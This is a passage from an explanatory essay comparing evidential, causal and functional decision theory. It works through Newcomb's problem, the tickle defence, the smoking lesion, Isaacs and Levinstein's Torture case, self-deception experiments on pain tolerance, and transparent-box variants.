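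If *d* stayed at 0.8 throughout deliberation, one-boxing would always look better and the agent would almost always decide to take one box. Skyrms assumed instead that *d* shrinks smoothly to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act, because an agent that is sure what it will do has little left to learn from doing it. He meant this assumption to capture Eells's idea, and one might expect it to lead to two-boxing.

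A strong preference often does not reveal what is in the box. An undecided agent still regards its act as strong evidence of the contents, so it leans towards one box. As it becomes surer that it will take one box, *d* falls until it equals *k*/*M*, where the two acts are equally good. If the agent leans any further towards one box, *d* drops below *k*/*M*, two-boxing looks better, and the agent moves back. It therefore settles just short of certainty that it will take one box. There is another, unstable tie close to certain two-boxing. An agent that starts out more inclined to two-box than this ends up taking both boxes, while one that starts out less inclined moves to the stable tie near one-boxing.

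Skyrms's argument doesn't depend on exactly how *d* shrinks. For example, *d* could be 3.2*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0.8 when the agent is evenly undecided and zero when it is certain.

| *k*/*M* | Resting point: credence that it will take both boxes | Starting credence it must exceed to end up taking both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.03% | 99.97% |

If *k*/*M* is above 0.8, there is no resting point, and every agent with any doubt that it will take one box ends up taking both. As the preference for the prize grows, the resting point approaches certain one-boxing, and only agents that were practically sure from the start that they would take both boxes end up doing so. Skyrms writes that an agent at the resting point is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", but when the preference is strong, the doubts are so slight that an observer could hardly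 tell this agent from a committed one-boxer.

Huttegger thinks both acts are arguably permissible at the resting point, because the agent judges them equally good. CDT permits only two-boxing, so the tickle defence has failed to make the theories agree.

### Huttegger's repair

Eells responded to Skyrms by adding a sense of urgency, so that an agent that wants to decide soon avoids lingering in indecision. Huttegger objects that this is a new decision theory, because impatience isn't part of an agent's preferences over outcomes. He also doubts that urgency alone would favour two boxes over one.

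Skyrms had the agent stop deliberating as soon as the two acts were equally good, even though its act was still evidence about the box. But a careful agent has a reason to keep going if there is evidence left to uncover. Huttegger therefore lets the probability of a full box given one-boxing and the probability given two-boxing change as the agent learns about its inclinations. The two probabilities move towards each other whatever the agent is currently leaning towards, and once they meet, they stay together. He calls this the *independence dynamics*.

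An agent that initially thinks its act is strong evidence may lean towards one box. As it reflects, the gap between the probabilities shrinks. Once the gap falls below *k*/*M*, two-boxing becomes the better act, and the agent eventually becomes certain that it will take both boxes. The tie at which Skyrms's agent stayed is now unstable, because any further reflection makes two-boxing better.

In the simplest version of the model, the two conditional probabilities must add up to 1, so the agent ends up thinking the box is equally likely to be full or empty. Huttegger regards this as an artefact. When he lets the probabilities vary separately and adds a plausible assumption about an agent that is sure to take both boxes, the agent ends up certain that the box is empty.

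A strong preference no longer determines the agent's final choice, but it still affects how long the agent takes to switch to two-boxing. Suppose that each round of reflection halves the gap, starting from 0.8. At the usual stakes, two-boxing becomes better after ten rounds. With $1 in the open box instead of $1,000, it takes twenty. An agent that had to choose after fifteen rounds would take both boxes in the first case and one box in the second. The same deadline would therefore lead to different advice for people who differ only in how much they care about the prize.

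### Why the repair doesn't carry over to Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, once the act is no evidence of what is in the box, two-boxing is better by *k* however likely the box is to be full. Khan shows that Huttegger's method relies on this kind of structure by applying the method to a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth 10 and travelling to Aleppo lowers the payoff by 1.

Under EDT, staying in Damascus is worth 10 times the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the traveller stays. Fleeing is worth 10 times the probability that Death is in Damascus given that she flees, minus 1. The options tie when the probability that Death is in Aleppo given staying, plus the same probability given fleeing, equals 0.9. If reflection makes both probabilities 0.6, she should stay. If it makes both 0.3, she should flee. The tickle defence implies only that the two probabilities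 become equal, so it doesn't settle which option she should choose.

In Newcomb's problem, the acts tie when the two probabilities differ by *k*/*M*, so they never tie when the probabilities are equal. Khan calls the set of ties the *plane of indifference* and proves that, in a wide range of problems with two acts and two states, its position determines whether the details of the tickle matter. They do matter in Death in Damascus, where a deliberating agent that follows CDT may settle on a slightly less than even chance of fleeing. Khan concludes that making an agent that follows EDT match it requires more questionable assumptions. Even a complete account of self-knowledge would therefore not reconcile the two theories in every problem.

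### A predictor that knows more than the agent

Huttegger does not claim that reflection always uncovers everything. The predictor may know more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent can learn by examining its beliefs and desires. If so, the act is still evidence about what is in the box when deliberation ends, and EDT may still recommend one-boxing.

Huttegger argues that an agent in this position lacks *integrity*. An agent acts with integrity if its choice depends only on its credences, its utilities and a decision rule that it accepts. An agent whose act reveals something beyond these must believe that hidden factors also influence what it does, so it is partly watching itself as an outside investigator would. Huttegger adds that an agent following CDT may be in the same situation. It takes both boxes but can't be sure that it does so only for its own reasons, so it "may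 choose correctly for the wrong reasons".

Frank Ramsey held a broader view that would remove the exception. He thought that our present choices are, from our own point of view, irrelevant to any past event, although other people can treat them as signs of the past. If he was right, an agent choosing between the boxes should never treat its choice as evidence of an earlier prediction, and EDT would recommend both boxes without introspection. Huttegger defends this view only for agents with integrity.

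Neal rules out the tickle defence by definition. On his account, a Newcomb problem is genuine only if noticing one's own inclinations leaves one's confidence in the prediction at *R*. He also observes that Eells's result requires all the participants to be perfectly rational, but a genuine problem needs some people who take one box and some who take both.

This stipulation can't show that such cases occur, but they are possible. People are often surprised by their own decisions, and a scanner might detect causes of a decision that reflection would never reveal. Under Neal's condition, the conditional probabilities stay fixed during deliberation, and this assumption leads a deliberating agent who follows EDT to take one box. The tickle defence is therefore better at defending EDT in the smoking case than at supporting two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed accepts the defence for realistic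 medical cases, where the common cause works through desires, but still defends taking one box.

### Genes, buttons and ice cream

*Counterfactuals* asks why most people treat the lesion and the prediction so differently. When we imagine a one-boxer taking both boxes, we imagine that the predictor would have foreseen it, but when we imagine a non-smoker smoking, we don't imagine that they would have had the lesion. Yet the causal structure looks the same. The lesion causes both the smoking and the cancer, and a person's brain state causes both the decision and the prediction.

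Contributors to the forum LessWrong have tried to make Newcomb's problem more like the lesion case by changing the predictor. In one version, the predictor reads only the agent's DNA and fills the closed box for people who lack a gene found in most two-boxers. It still makes a prediction, as in Newcomb's problem, but bases it on a biological trait, like the lesion. People who take one box in the original problem and smoke in the lesion case have to decide which of the two this version resembles.

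*Functional Decision Theory* distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion by what depends on the agent's decision procedure. The prediction depends on the procedure's output, but the lesion only determines whether the agent likes smoking, and hence which of two procedures it runs. Because the lesion does not depend on the output, the paper's model of an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem cannot be reused for the lesion, and an FDT agent has no reason to abstain. On this description of the lesion, the tickle defence should also apply to Eve, since if she can tell whether she likes smoking, she already knows whether she has the lesion.

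The LessWrong essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* argues for the evidential side with a game in which players have no desire that they could notice. People with one gene live to 100 on average, and those with another die of cancer at 40. A perfect predictor announces that everyone who presses button A has the first gene and everyone who presses B has the second. Its author would press A, and would pay a great deal for the chance. With a less accurate predictor, the acceptable price should fall only gradually. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about each button, EDT supports paying up to 80% of what the longer life is worth, and at 51% it still supports paying up to 2%.

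The same essay discusses Newcomb's Soda, in which a soda the agent has already drunk determines whether the agent gets a million dollars and influences which ice cream the agent chooses. Choosing chocolate is evidence of the million, while choosing vanilla pays a sure $1,000. The essay recommends chocolate, except when earlier subjects did not know about the link between the soda and the ice cream.

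That exception matters because evidence from other people is useful only if they chose in the way the agent is choosing. In the author's example, 90% of people with the good gene press A without thinking, and 10% of people with the bad gene press A because they reason that doing so would be evidence of the good gene. Pressing A is then generally evidence of the good gene, but anyone who presses it for that reason must have the bad gene. Likewise, a study of smokers who had never heard of the lesion might provide no evidence about people who have heard of it and are deciding whether to abstain.

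A strong preference makes it hard to dismiss a study on these grounds. Suppose an agent thinks there is only a 1% chance that a study with a difference of 0.48 applies to people who reason as it does, and otherwise expects no correlation. If it thinks it is equally likely to smoke whether or not the study applies, the difference its act makes is still 0.0048. This is nearly five times the threshold when *k*/*M* is 0.001, so EDT recommends abstaining.

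### Sjölander's causal model

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) compares the theories by asking which one a policy-maker should teach to a whole population. His model of the lesion case has one variable for the theory each person follows and another for their beliefs. The lesion affects smoking and cancer, but he assumes it affects neither the theory nor the beliefs. He also allows smoking to cause cancer in some people.

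He scores a theory by the average utility people would have if everybody followed it. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT, provided that people have the accurate beliefs their theory requires and that the theory affects their utility only through what they do. This is because teaching people a theory can change whether they smoke but not who has the lesion. If smoking is harmless and pleasant, a population that abstains because smoking is evidence of the lesion gets just as much cancer and less enjoyment.

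The result depends on how he defines EDT. His EDT follower looks at how smokers and non-smokers fare on average in the population, and ignores any way it differs from them. But in his model, the lesion can affect smoking only among people who follow neither EDT nor CDT, because followers of either theory act as their theory and beliefs determine. An EDT follower who took account of this would see that its own choice was no evidence of the lesion, and would smoke if smoking was harmless. So the proof counts against relying on population averages, which the tickle defence was designed to stop EDT followers from doing.

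Sjölander has a related complaint about his own version of CDT, which also relies on averages. If smoking would be good for 60% of people and bad for the other 40%, everyone who follows that theory smokes. He therefore proposes *personal decision theory*, which tells people to do what they believe would be best in their own case. Under his assumptions, it does at least as well as any other theory in the lesion problem.

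In Newcomb's problem, he allows the theory people follow to influence the prediction, for example through their eye movements or neural activity. Teaching them CDT instead of EDT may then lead the predictor to leave more of their boxes empty. Let Δ be the resulting increase in the probability of an empty box. If the predictor is accurate enough for people who follow EDT to take one box, CDT gives the higher average payoff only when Δ is less than *k*/*M*. The same ratio appeared in EDT's threshold for the evidence an act provides, but here it limits a causal effect of the theory people follow.

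For the lesion, Δ is zero, so CDT does better however much people fear cancer. If a predictor can detect how people reason, and people strongly prefer the prize, even a small Δ can reverse the ranking. At the usual stakes, pupils who learned CDT would end up poorer on average than pupils who learned EDT if the lesson raised the probability of an empty box by just over one in a thousand, although each of them would still gain $1,000 by taking both boxes when they chose.

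## Is it irrational to act for the sake of good news?

Someone who gives up a harmless pleasure because abstaining is a good sign gets the good sign but does not change their health. In 1981 Lewis made this complaint a general objection to EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein quote his accusation that EDT manages the news and "commends the ostrich as rational", a reference to the bird's supposed habit of burying its head to avoid seeing danger.

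Lewis had already seen the ostrich comparison in *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980), which Stalnaker wrote in May 1972, just after learning of Newcomb's problem. The letter proposed the counterfactual kind of expected utility that Gibbard and Harper also defend. Stalnaker wrote that an act can make a good state more probable without contributing to it, "but only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for acting. Such a person changes the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same.

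The charge matters most for an agent with a strong preference because, under EDT, the more the agent cares about the prize, the more it will give up for a sign of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". A causalist need not ignore all news, however. According to *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* (Gallow 2020), EDT's mistake lies in the kind of news it manages. News that an act would make things worse is a good reason to avoid it, and Mary has such news when she learns from her own willingness to shoot that she would probably miss. News that the box was empty all along is not such a reason, because it has no bearing on what either act would achieve.

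### Why Newcomb's problem is a poor test

Isaacs and Levinstein think that Lewis was right about EDT but that his case can't prove it. Philosophers still disagree about how many boxes to take, and EDT's calculation has a natural defence. To know how well things will go if you take one box, you should look only at the possible worlds in which you take one box, and in most of those the box is full.

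Other theories recommend one-boxing for reasons unrelated to good news. Functional decision theory (FDT) uses a formula of the same form as CDT's, but doesn't treat the prediction as beyond the agent's control. Cohesive Decision Theory, which Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010, tells agents to do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to do at the beginning of their lives, before anyone had made any predictions. Critics may think these theories are wrong about what an agent controls, but neither values an act for being a good sign. So people who take one box aren't necessarily acting for the sake of good news. To show that EDT is irrational because it values good news, we need a case in which it recommends something foolish and the other theories don't.

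### A prisoner and a red light

Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case called Torture. A fiendish organization has abducted John, and this is what happens to him:

1. His captors toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will eventually free him unharmed. If it lands tails, they will torture him.
2. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell, and a light flashes in each. After tails, the light is red with 90% probability and green with 10%. After heads, these probabilities are reversed.
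3. If John sees green, he has no decision to make. If he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that it will certainly flash red in any later round. Paying in the second round just loses the dollar.
4. His captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in.
5. John is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red.

John now sees a red light. He cares a little about money and far more about avoiding torture.

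If John doesn't pay, the light is ordinary evidence, and his credence that he faces torture should be 0.9. If he does pay, the two lights must be red then red or green then red, because a payer who sees red first ensures that the second light is also red. With two red lights, the second adds no evidence, and the first leaves a 90% chance of torture. With a green and a red, the lights cancel out, and the chance is 50%. John doesn't know which sequence he is in, so his credence in torture, given that he pays, is between 0.5 and 0.9.

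Paying is therefore good news, and EDT recommends it if John's fear is strong enough. But the coin has already landed, and paying a dollar can't change the result. CDT therefore recommends keeping the money, and so does FDT, since the coin doesn't depend on John's decision procedure either. Paying only makes John's situation look better. It doesn't protect him from a mistake he might make later, the way paying not to look inside Newcomb's box might.

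Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the tickle defence gives EDT little help here. In the smoking lesion, a craving the agent can notice may provide all the evidence. In Torture, however, the evidence comes from what John actually does when he sees red, and no feeling can replace that.

### Which round is it?

The calculation depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know what time it is. Philosophers dispute this in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss and make her forget any earlier waking. Some accept what Michael Titelbaum calls the Relevance Limiting Thesis, which says that information about where or when you are should not change your credences about what the world is like. When John sees red, all he learns about the world is that he sees red at least once.

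If the thesis is true, EDT doesn't recommend paying, because John's credence in torture is 0.495 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.84, whether he pays or not. Paying can't affect whether he sees at least one red light, since he has to see one before he can pay.

Most philosophers who work on these problems reject the thesis, but Isaacs and Levinstein change the case so that it no longer matters whether the thesis is true. One light is now bright and the other dim, in an order decided by a second fair coin, so John can no longer have the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, he learns that one of his lights is dim and red. This is a fact about the world, and the main views about such reasoning agree on the figures.

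Suppose that 2,000 prisoners never pay and 2,000 always do, and that each outcome of the coins and lights occurs exactly as often as we would expect.

| | Never pay | Always pay |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners who face torture | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, number who see a dim red light | 900 | 945 |
| Prisoners who go free | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, number who see a dim red light | 100 | 145 |
| Share of those seeing a dim red light who face torture | 90% | 86.7% |

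Paying creates 45 extra sightings of a dim red light among the prisoners who face torture and 45 among those who will go free. The second group started with far fewer sightings, so its share of the total rises and a dim red light becomes a slightly less terrible sign, even though the same number of people face torture.

Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that the argument from riches now counts against EDT, because payers are tortured as often as non-payers and also lose money. An evidentialist could answer with Ahmed's standard, which compares people who have the same information. Among prisoners who see a dim red light, payers fare better, by 86.7% to 90%. This answer is consistent, but it makes the standard look worse, because the payers have improved their group's record only by adding people to the group.

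### How much would a frightened prisoner pay?

In the version with bright and dim lights, John's probability of escaping torture is 0.9 if he pays and 0.867 if he doesn't, a difference *d* of about 0.033. If he pays when he sees a dim red light, he will usually see red in both rounds and, since he always decides the same way, pay twice. His expected cost is therefore about $1.92. Under EDT, he should pay if *M*, the value to him of escaping torture, is more than about $58.

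Almost anyone would value escaping torture at far more than that. If it is worth $1 million to John, then under EDT he should pay up to about $17,000 for each red light. If it is worth $10 million, the limit is about $170,000. The lights are equally informative in both cases, and paying has no effect on the coin in either. Under CDT, John should pay nothing, however frightened he is.

In Newcomb's problem, EDT's sensitivity to *M* can look like proper concern for a valuable prize. That sensitivity is much harder to defend here, because it leads the people with the most to fear to spend the most on something that can't protect them.

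### Can EDT refuse to pay?

An evidentialist could add a *ratifiability* requirement, under which agents may choose only acts that still look best once they are sure they will choose them. Suppose John is sure he will pay at every red light. He would then think that withholding the dollar this once would save him money without making torture any more likely, so paying seems to fail the requirement. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that the requirement would plausibly change EDT's advice, but they are sceptical of it because it sometimes forbids every option, as it would for the man who meets Death in Damascus. An evidentialist might accept that result, but would then be defending a revised theory instead of the simple formula.

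Ahmed instead points out that "ostrich-like" can mean several things, some of which apply to every standard theory and some of which don't apply even to EDT. He favours a definition on which an ostrich-like theory recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because it judges acts by the credences you have beforehand, and taking the pill would be evidence that you are about to *believe* things are fantastic, not that they are.

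Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and don't want to argue over a word. They offer their own comparison with a company that warns its customers the day before they get a migraine. For an extra fee, it will also send false alarms, so that each alarm is less upsetting. EDT recommends against paying the fee, because the headaches will be just as frequent. But if an alarm has already arrived, it would be good news to learn that you had once paid for false ones. John's payment today is evidence that he paid in an earlier round, which is why EDT favors it. So EDT doesn't recommend self-delusion by Ahmed's definition, but John still loses his dollar.

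A second case, XOR Blackmail, comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. In its usual form, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter demanding $1,000. In the letter, the predictor explains that it wrote to her because either she has termites or she will pay the $1,000, but not both.

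Given the letter, paying means there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying. If the predictor is perfect, EDT would recommend paying any demand below $1 million. But payers have termites as often as anyone else. They receive the letter when they have no termites, while people who refuse receive it when they do. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. Isaacs and Levinstein think this case also supports Lewis's charge, but they prefer Torture, which needs no exotic predictor and in which John tampers with the signal himself.

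### Paying for hope

None of this depends on how John feels in his cell, because EDT's recommendation is based on the torture, not on his dread of it. But an act can cause a feeling about an outcome even when it can't cause the outcome, as with the agent that had to wait an hour before opening the box.

Let *h* be the value of spending the wait certain that the box is full instead of certain that it is empty, and assume that the feeling rises in proportion to the agent's credence. As before, *a* and *b* are the probabilities of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing. Under CDT:

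- One-boxing is worth *pM* + *ah*.
- Two-boxing is worth *pM* + *bh* + *k*.
- One-boxing is therefore better when *hd* exceeds *k*.

Under CDT, the prize always cancels out, but the hope does not, because the act causes it. (In the example of the hour's wait, the quantity *g* was *hd*.) Under EDT, the hope adds to the prize, and one-boxing is better when (*M* + *h*)*d* exceeds *k*.

This assumes that the agent updates on its own act. CDT allows this because it is a theory of how to choose, and it leaves the agent free to learn from what it has chosen, as Stalnaker pointed out in his letter. Someone who has taken both boxes should bet against getting the million, but someone who has taken one box should bet on getting it. Choosing differently would have changed the fair odds on such a bet, but not what was in the box. An agent that refused to update would feel the same after either choice,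 so *h* would give it no reason to prefer either.

With a 90% predictor and $1,000 in the open box, CDT recommends one-boxing only if *h* exceeds $1,250. Suppose being certain of a million is worth $50 a day more to the agent than being certain of nothing. Then *h* reaches $1,250 after 25 days, so CDT recommends two-boxing if the box opens tomorrow and one-boxing if it opens in a month. With a 51% predictor, the wait would have to be more than 1,000 days for CDT to recommend one-boxing.

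A strong preference can therefore affect CDT's advice indirectly. The more people care about the prize, the more they usually hope for it and dread losing it, so *h* tends to grow with *M*. If *h* is 1% of a million-dollar prize, *hd* is $8,000 and a causalist should leave the thousand. If *h* is 0.1% of the prize, *hd* is only $800 and the causalist should take the thousand.

Under CDT, disappointment counts against one-boxing. Suppose the agent also cares about every rise or fall in its credence when the box opens, and a change from certainty that the box is empty to certainty that it is full is worth *s*. The expected change in credence is *p* − *a* after one-boxing and *p* − *b* after two-boxing, so one-boxing loses *sd* relative to two-boxing and is better only if (*h* − *s*)*d* exceeds *k*. An agent that hates dashed hopes as much as it enjoys hoping therefore has no reason to one-box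 for the sake of hope. Under EDT, *s* drops out because an agent that conditions on its act expects no change in credence on average.

Lewis didn't object to paying for hope. It can be justified in the same way as paying for a concert, since the buyer gets an experience they would otherwise have missed. John can't easily defend his dollar this way, because paying in the first round guarantees him a second red light when he might have seen a green one, and that is a poor way to get peace of mind.

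### Cold water and healthy hearts

People do seem willing to act for the sake of a good sign. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested this on 38 undergraduates. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students thought they were taking part in research on the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics". Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, describe the procedure, which took place at a medical facility:

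1. Each student held an arm in cold water until they could no longer stand the pain.
2. The experimenters then told them about an inborn heart condition that shortens life and makes it worse, and showed them charts of life expectancy for the two types of heart.
3. Some students heard that a bad heart increases tolerance of cold water after exercise. Others heard that it reduces it.
4. Everyone pedalled an exercise bike for a minute and then repeated the cold-water test.

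Most of the students changed their tolerance in whichever direction they believed was the sign of a healthy heart. The two groups moved in opposite directions after the same exercise, so tiredness or practice can't explain both shifts. The students who wanted to show greater tolerance had to endure extra pain, while the others only had to take their arms out sooner.

Most also denied having tried to influence the result, and the Stanford University News Service reports that the few who admitted it had less confidence in the diagnosis. The psychology website Dinámicas Grupales says nine people admitted it. About 20% of them thought they had the healthier heart, compared with 60% of those who denied it. The first group is so small that this comparison depends on a couple of answers, but the direction is plausible because, as Tversky told a Stanford colloquium, people have to deny the attempt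 to themselves before they can infer that they are in better health.

The experiment doesn't reveal whether the students were following anything like EDT. They may have wanted healthy hearts and treated the sign as if it were the thing itself. They may have wanted to feel relieved, which CDT could approve of, or to look healthy to the experimenters. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec favour an explanation in terms of feeling. In their model, the total utility of an act is its ordinary outcome utility plus a weight, λ, multiplied by its diagnostic utility. If *v*(θ) is the pleasure or pain of discovering that one has trait θ, the diagnostic utility of act *x* is

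Σ *v*(θ)*p*(θ given *x*) − Σ *v*(θ)*p*(θ),

which is how much the act improves the person's expected view of themselves. When there are only two types of heart, the gap in diagnostic utility between two acts is the difference in *v* multiplied by *d*. Multiply this by λ and we have *hd* again.

If you keep your arm in the water *because* you want a good result, your endurance is no longer much of a sign of a healthy heart. A follower of EDT who knew its own motive would see that *d* had fallen to almost nothing and take its arm out when it hurt. The students could get their good news only by not noticing how they had got it. Newcomb's problem is different, at least if the predictor foresees choices made for any reason. One-boxing in order to feel hopeful is then as good a sign as one-boxing for any other reason, and the agent can enjoy the hope while knowing why it one-boxed.

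Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what the students who denied it believed. Quattrone and Tversky argued that many of them believed both that they had tried to shift their tolerance and that they hadn't, and were unaware of the first belief. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, argues that we don't need the hidden belief to explain what they did. The students only had to want a good sign and believe that a change in tolerance would be one. That desire and belief could have led them to act without believing, at any level, that they were doing it on purpose. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that whatever produced the shift had to register both the student's natural tolerance and the faked one, which a mere bias seems unlikely to do. On both accounts, the students were unaware of a fact about themselves that would have undermined the good news, so the disagreement matters little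 here.

Later research also suggests that people need room for doubt about why they acted. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, proposed that people deceive themselves this way when a situation is vague enough for them to treat their own action as something they merely observed. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014) found that women changed their pain tolerance to get good news about the future quality of their skin, but their ratings of their own effort implied the opposite.

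A person who badly wants good news may try harder to produce it but believe it less. In an experiment by Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, people repeatedly assessed their own performance in a competitive task, and the amount of self-deception varied with the money at stake. Their confidence was highest at moderate levels of self-deception. This fits the researchers' model, in which people who are aware of their motive discount what they tell themselves, though they may keep saying it.

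Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment involved no pain and less need for concealment. They gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Only one theory made a student's own vote a sign that like-minded people were voting too. Students who read that theory were more likely to say they would vote, although a single vote had the same causal effect under both. This is closer to what EDT recommends, since people can know that they are voting partly for the sake of the sign without spoiling it. But the students only stated an intention, and some may have imagined that their vote would somehow cause like-minded people to vote.

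### Signs of election

The Calvinist doctrine of predestination produced the same situation on a much larger scale. The Stanford University News Service reports that, at the Stanford colloquium, the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy drew on Max Weber's account of the Reformation. Catholics believed that good works affected their chances of entering heaven. Calvinists believed that God had settled the matter at birth, but they considered good works just as essential because they were a sign that God had chosen them.

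Tversky and Quattrone argued in 1985 that a Calvinist might have a stronger motive than a Catholic to avoid sin. A Catholic is judged on the total of good and bad deeds and can always confess, whereas for a Calvinist "even a single sinful deed is evidence enough" of not being among the chosen.

Suppose, for illustration, that a Calvinist is 60% confident of being chosen and would lose all of that confidence after one serious sin. The sin has a *d* of 0.6. If the same sin lowers a Catholic's chance of heaven by one in a thousand, and both value heaven equally, then under EDT the Calvinist has 600 times as much reason to resist as the Catholic. Under CDT, the Catholic has as much reason to resist as under EDT, but the Calvinist's desire for heaven provides no reason to resist.

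CDT can still recommend a blameless life to the Calvinist because of the assurance it brings. The wait to learn the outcome lasts until death, and decades of believing oneself saved instead of damned might be worth far more than the forbidden pleasures, so *hd* could easily exceed *k*.

Dupuy doesn't think such people are deceiving themselves. He distinguishes a rationality that plans for future benefits from one that seeks evidence today of one's salvation. He thinks the second may be just as valid when people can't know the causes of what will happen to them. This is a sympathetic account of why the Calvinist behaves well, but a causalist can accept it as psychology and still ask what the good behaviour achieves apart from comfort.

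The comfort also depends on what the believer takes to be a sign of election. If only deeds done from love of God count, a Calvinist who resists temptation for reassurance is like a student who knows why they are keeping their arm in the water. If God's choice settles what people do, whatever their reasons, resisting is a good sign even when done for reassurance.

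## What if you can see the outcome before you choose?

An agent that can see into the closed box learns nothing about its contents from its own choice, just as a Calvinist who had seen the list of the chosen would learn nothing about their salvation from signs of election. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, however badly the agent wants the million. Some people still think the agent should take only the closed box when the million is in plain view, in large part because the prize is so big.

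### What the predictor predicts

In 2006, Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, one holding $1,000 and the other holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. In Schwarz's version, from *On Functional Decision Theory*, the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box, as in the original problem. Because the agent sees the contents before choosing, it can make either prediction false by taking both boxes when the second is full and only the second when it is empty.

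MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, avoid this by following Drescher's more careful rule. The predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*, regardless of what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. The contrarian is now easy to predict, since it would take both full boxes. It therefore finds the second box empty, takes only that box and gets nothing.

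### Why the size of the prize drops out

Suppose the agent sees the million. The box is then full with probability 1 whichever act the agent performs, so *d* is zero and EDT's margin for one-boxing, *Md* − *k*, is −*k*. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. If the agent sees an empty box, taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing. CDT gives the same figures as EDT in both cases. Even a person whose life depends on the million should take both boxes after seeing it, because the million is already there.

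A good predictor can foresee this. If it is right 99% of the time, it leaves the second box empty for 99% of the agents that follow EDT or CDT, and MacDermott and colleagues calculate that these agents can expect to win $11,000. An agent that would leave the thousand if it saw the million, but take the thousand if the second box were empty, can expect $990,010. The gap grows with *M*, even though *M* doesn't affect what either theory recommends once the agent has looked.

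### Paying not to look

An agent that follows EDT can foresee this problem. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a case called Optional Newcomb, in which the second box is opaque again and the predictor has already filled it or left it empty. The experimenters will show the agent what is inside unless it pays them $1. The predictor reliably predicts whether the agent will pay and how many boxes it will take.

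The agent knows that if it looks in the box, it will take both boxes whatever it sees. The predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. If the agent doesn't look, it will take one box, which is probably full. Under EDT, it should therefore pay the dollar to avoid looking.

With a 99% predictor, an agent that follows EDT should pay up to $979,000 not to look, because not looking is worth $990,000 and looking is worth $11,000. This difference is *Md* − *k*, the same margin by which EDT favors one-boxing in the standard problem. The more the agent cares about the box's contents, the more it will pay not to see them. An agent that follows CDT pays nothing, because it takes both boxes either way.

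John, the prisoner who paid to rig a red light, also spent money to improve his evidence, but none of his later decisions depended on it. In Optional Newcomb, the agent expects to make a later choice that it now considers a mistake. It would rather commit itself to taking one box, but it can't, so it pays the dollar instead. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore find this case less of a problem for EDT than John's.

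A causalist may think this difference is unimportant, because the box is already full or empty when the agent pays, and the "mistake" that the payment prevents would have gained the agent $1,000. But the payment does change what the agent goes on to do, which John's payment could never do.

### The case for one box in full view

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend leaving the $1,000 even when you can see the million. They compare the problem with one from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a traveller is dying in the desert and a driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

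Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying, so EDT and CDT both recommend keeping the money. A traveller who follows either theory, and knows it, can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares think that paying the driver and leaving the thousand are equivalent choices. They suspect that people judge them differently because the money is vivid in one story and death is vivid in the other, or because cheating the driver seems wrong.

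The moral difference could matter more than they allow. The driver loses money if the traveller cheats, and the traveller has promised to pay. If keeping that promise is worth more than $1,000 to the traveller, CDT also recommends paying. Nobody has promised the predictor anything, so the intuition that the traveller should pay gives only limited support to one-boxing.

Yudkowsky and Soares also offer three arguments that apply directly to the boxes:

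- Agents that follow CDT or EDT would bind themselves to one-boxing if they had enough notice, so it should be rational to act as if they had.
- A rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, yet an agent that follows EDT would pay to wear a blindfold.
- Agents that leave the thousand almost always find the million.

The authors say the last argument gives the other two their force. Schwarz answers that this argument depends on how we measure success. Among people looking at a full box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. One-boxers do better only if we also count how often each kind of person sees a full box.

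If you can see the outcome before you choose, evidentialists agree with two-boxers that you should take both boxes. Two-boxers also do better by Ahmed's standard, which compares people who have the same information. To defend one-boxing in this case, we have to compare people before they have seen anything and explain why that comparison should still guide someone who has seen the outcome.

### How FDT reaches its answer

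Functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a procedure that takes in an observation and returns an act. An agent that sees a full box and follows FDT reasons like this:

1. It considers each act that its procedure might return on seeing a full box.
2. For each one, it works out what else would be different, including what the predictor would have predicted and so whether the box would be full.
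3. It chooses the act with the highest expected value, counting cases in which it would have seen an empty box.

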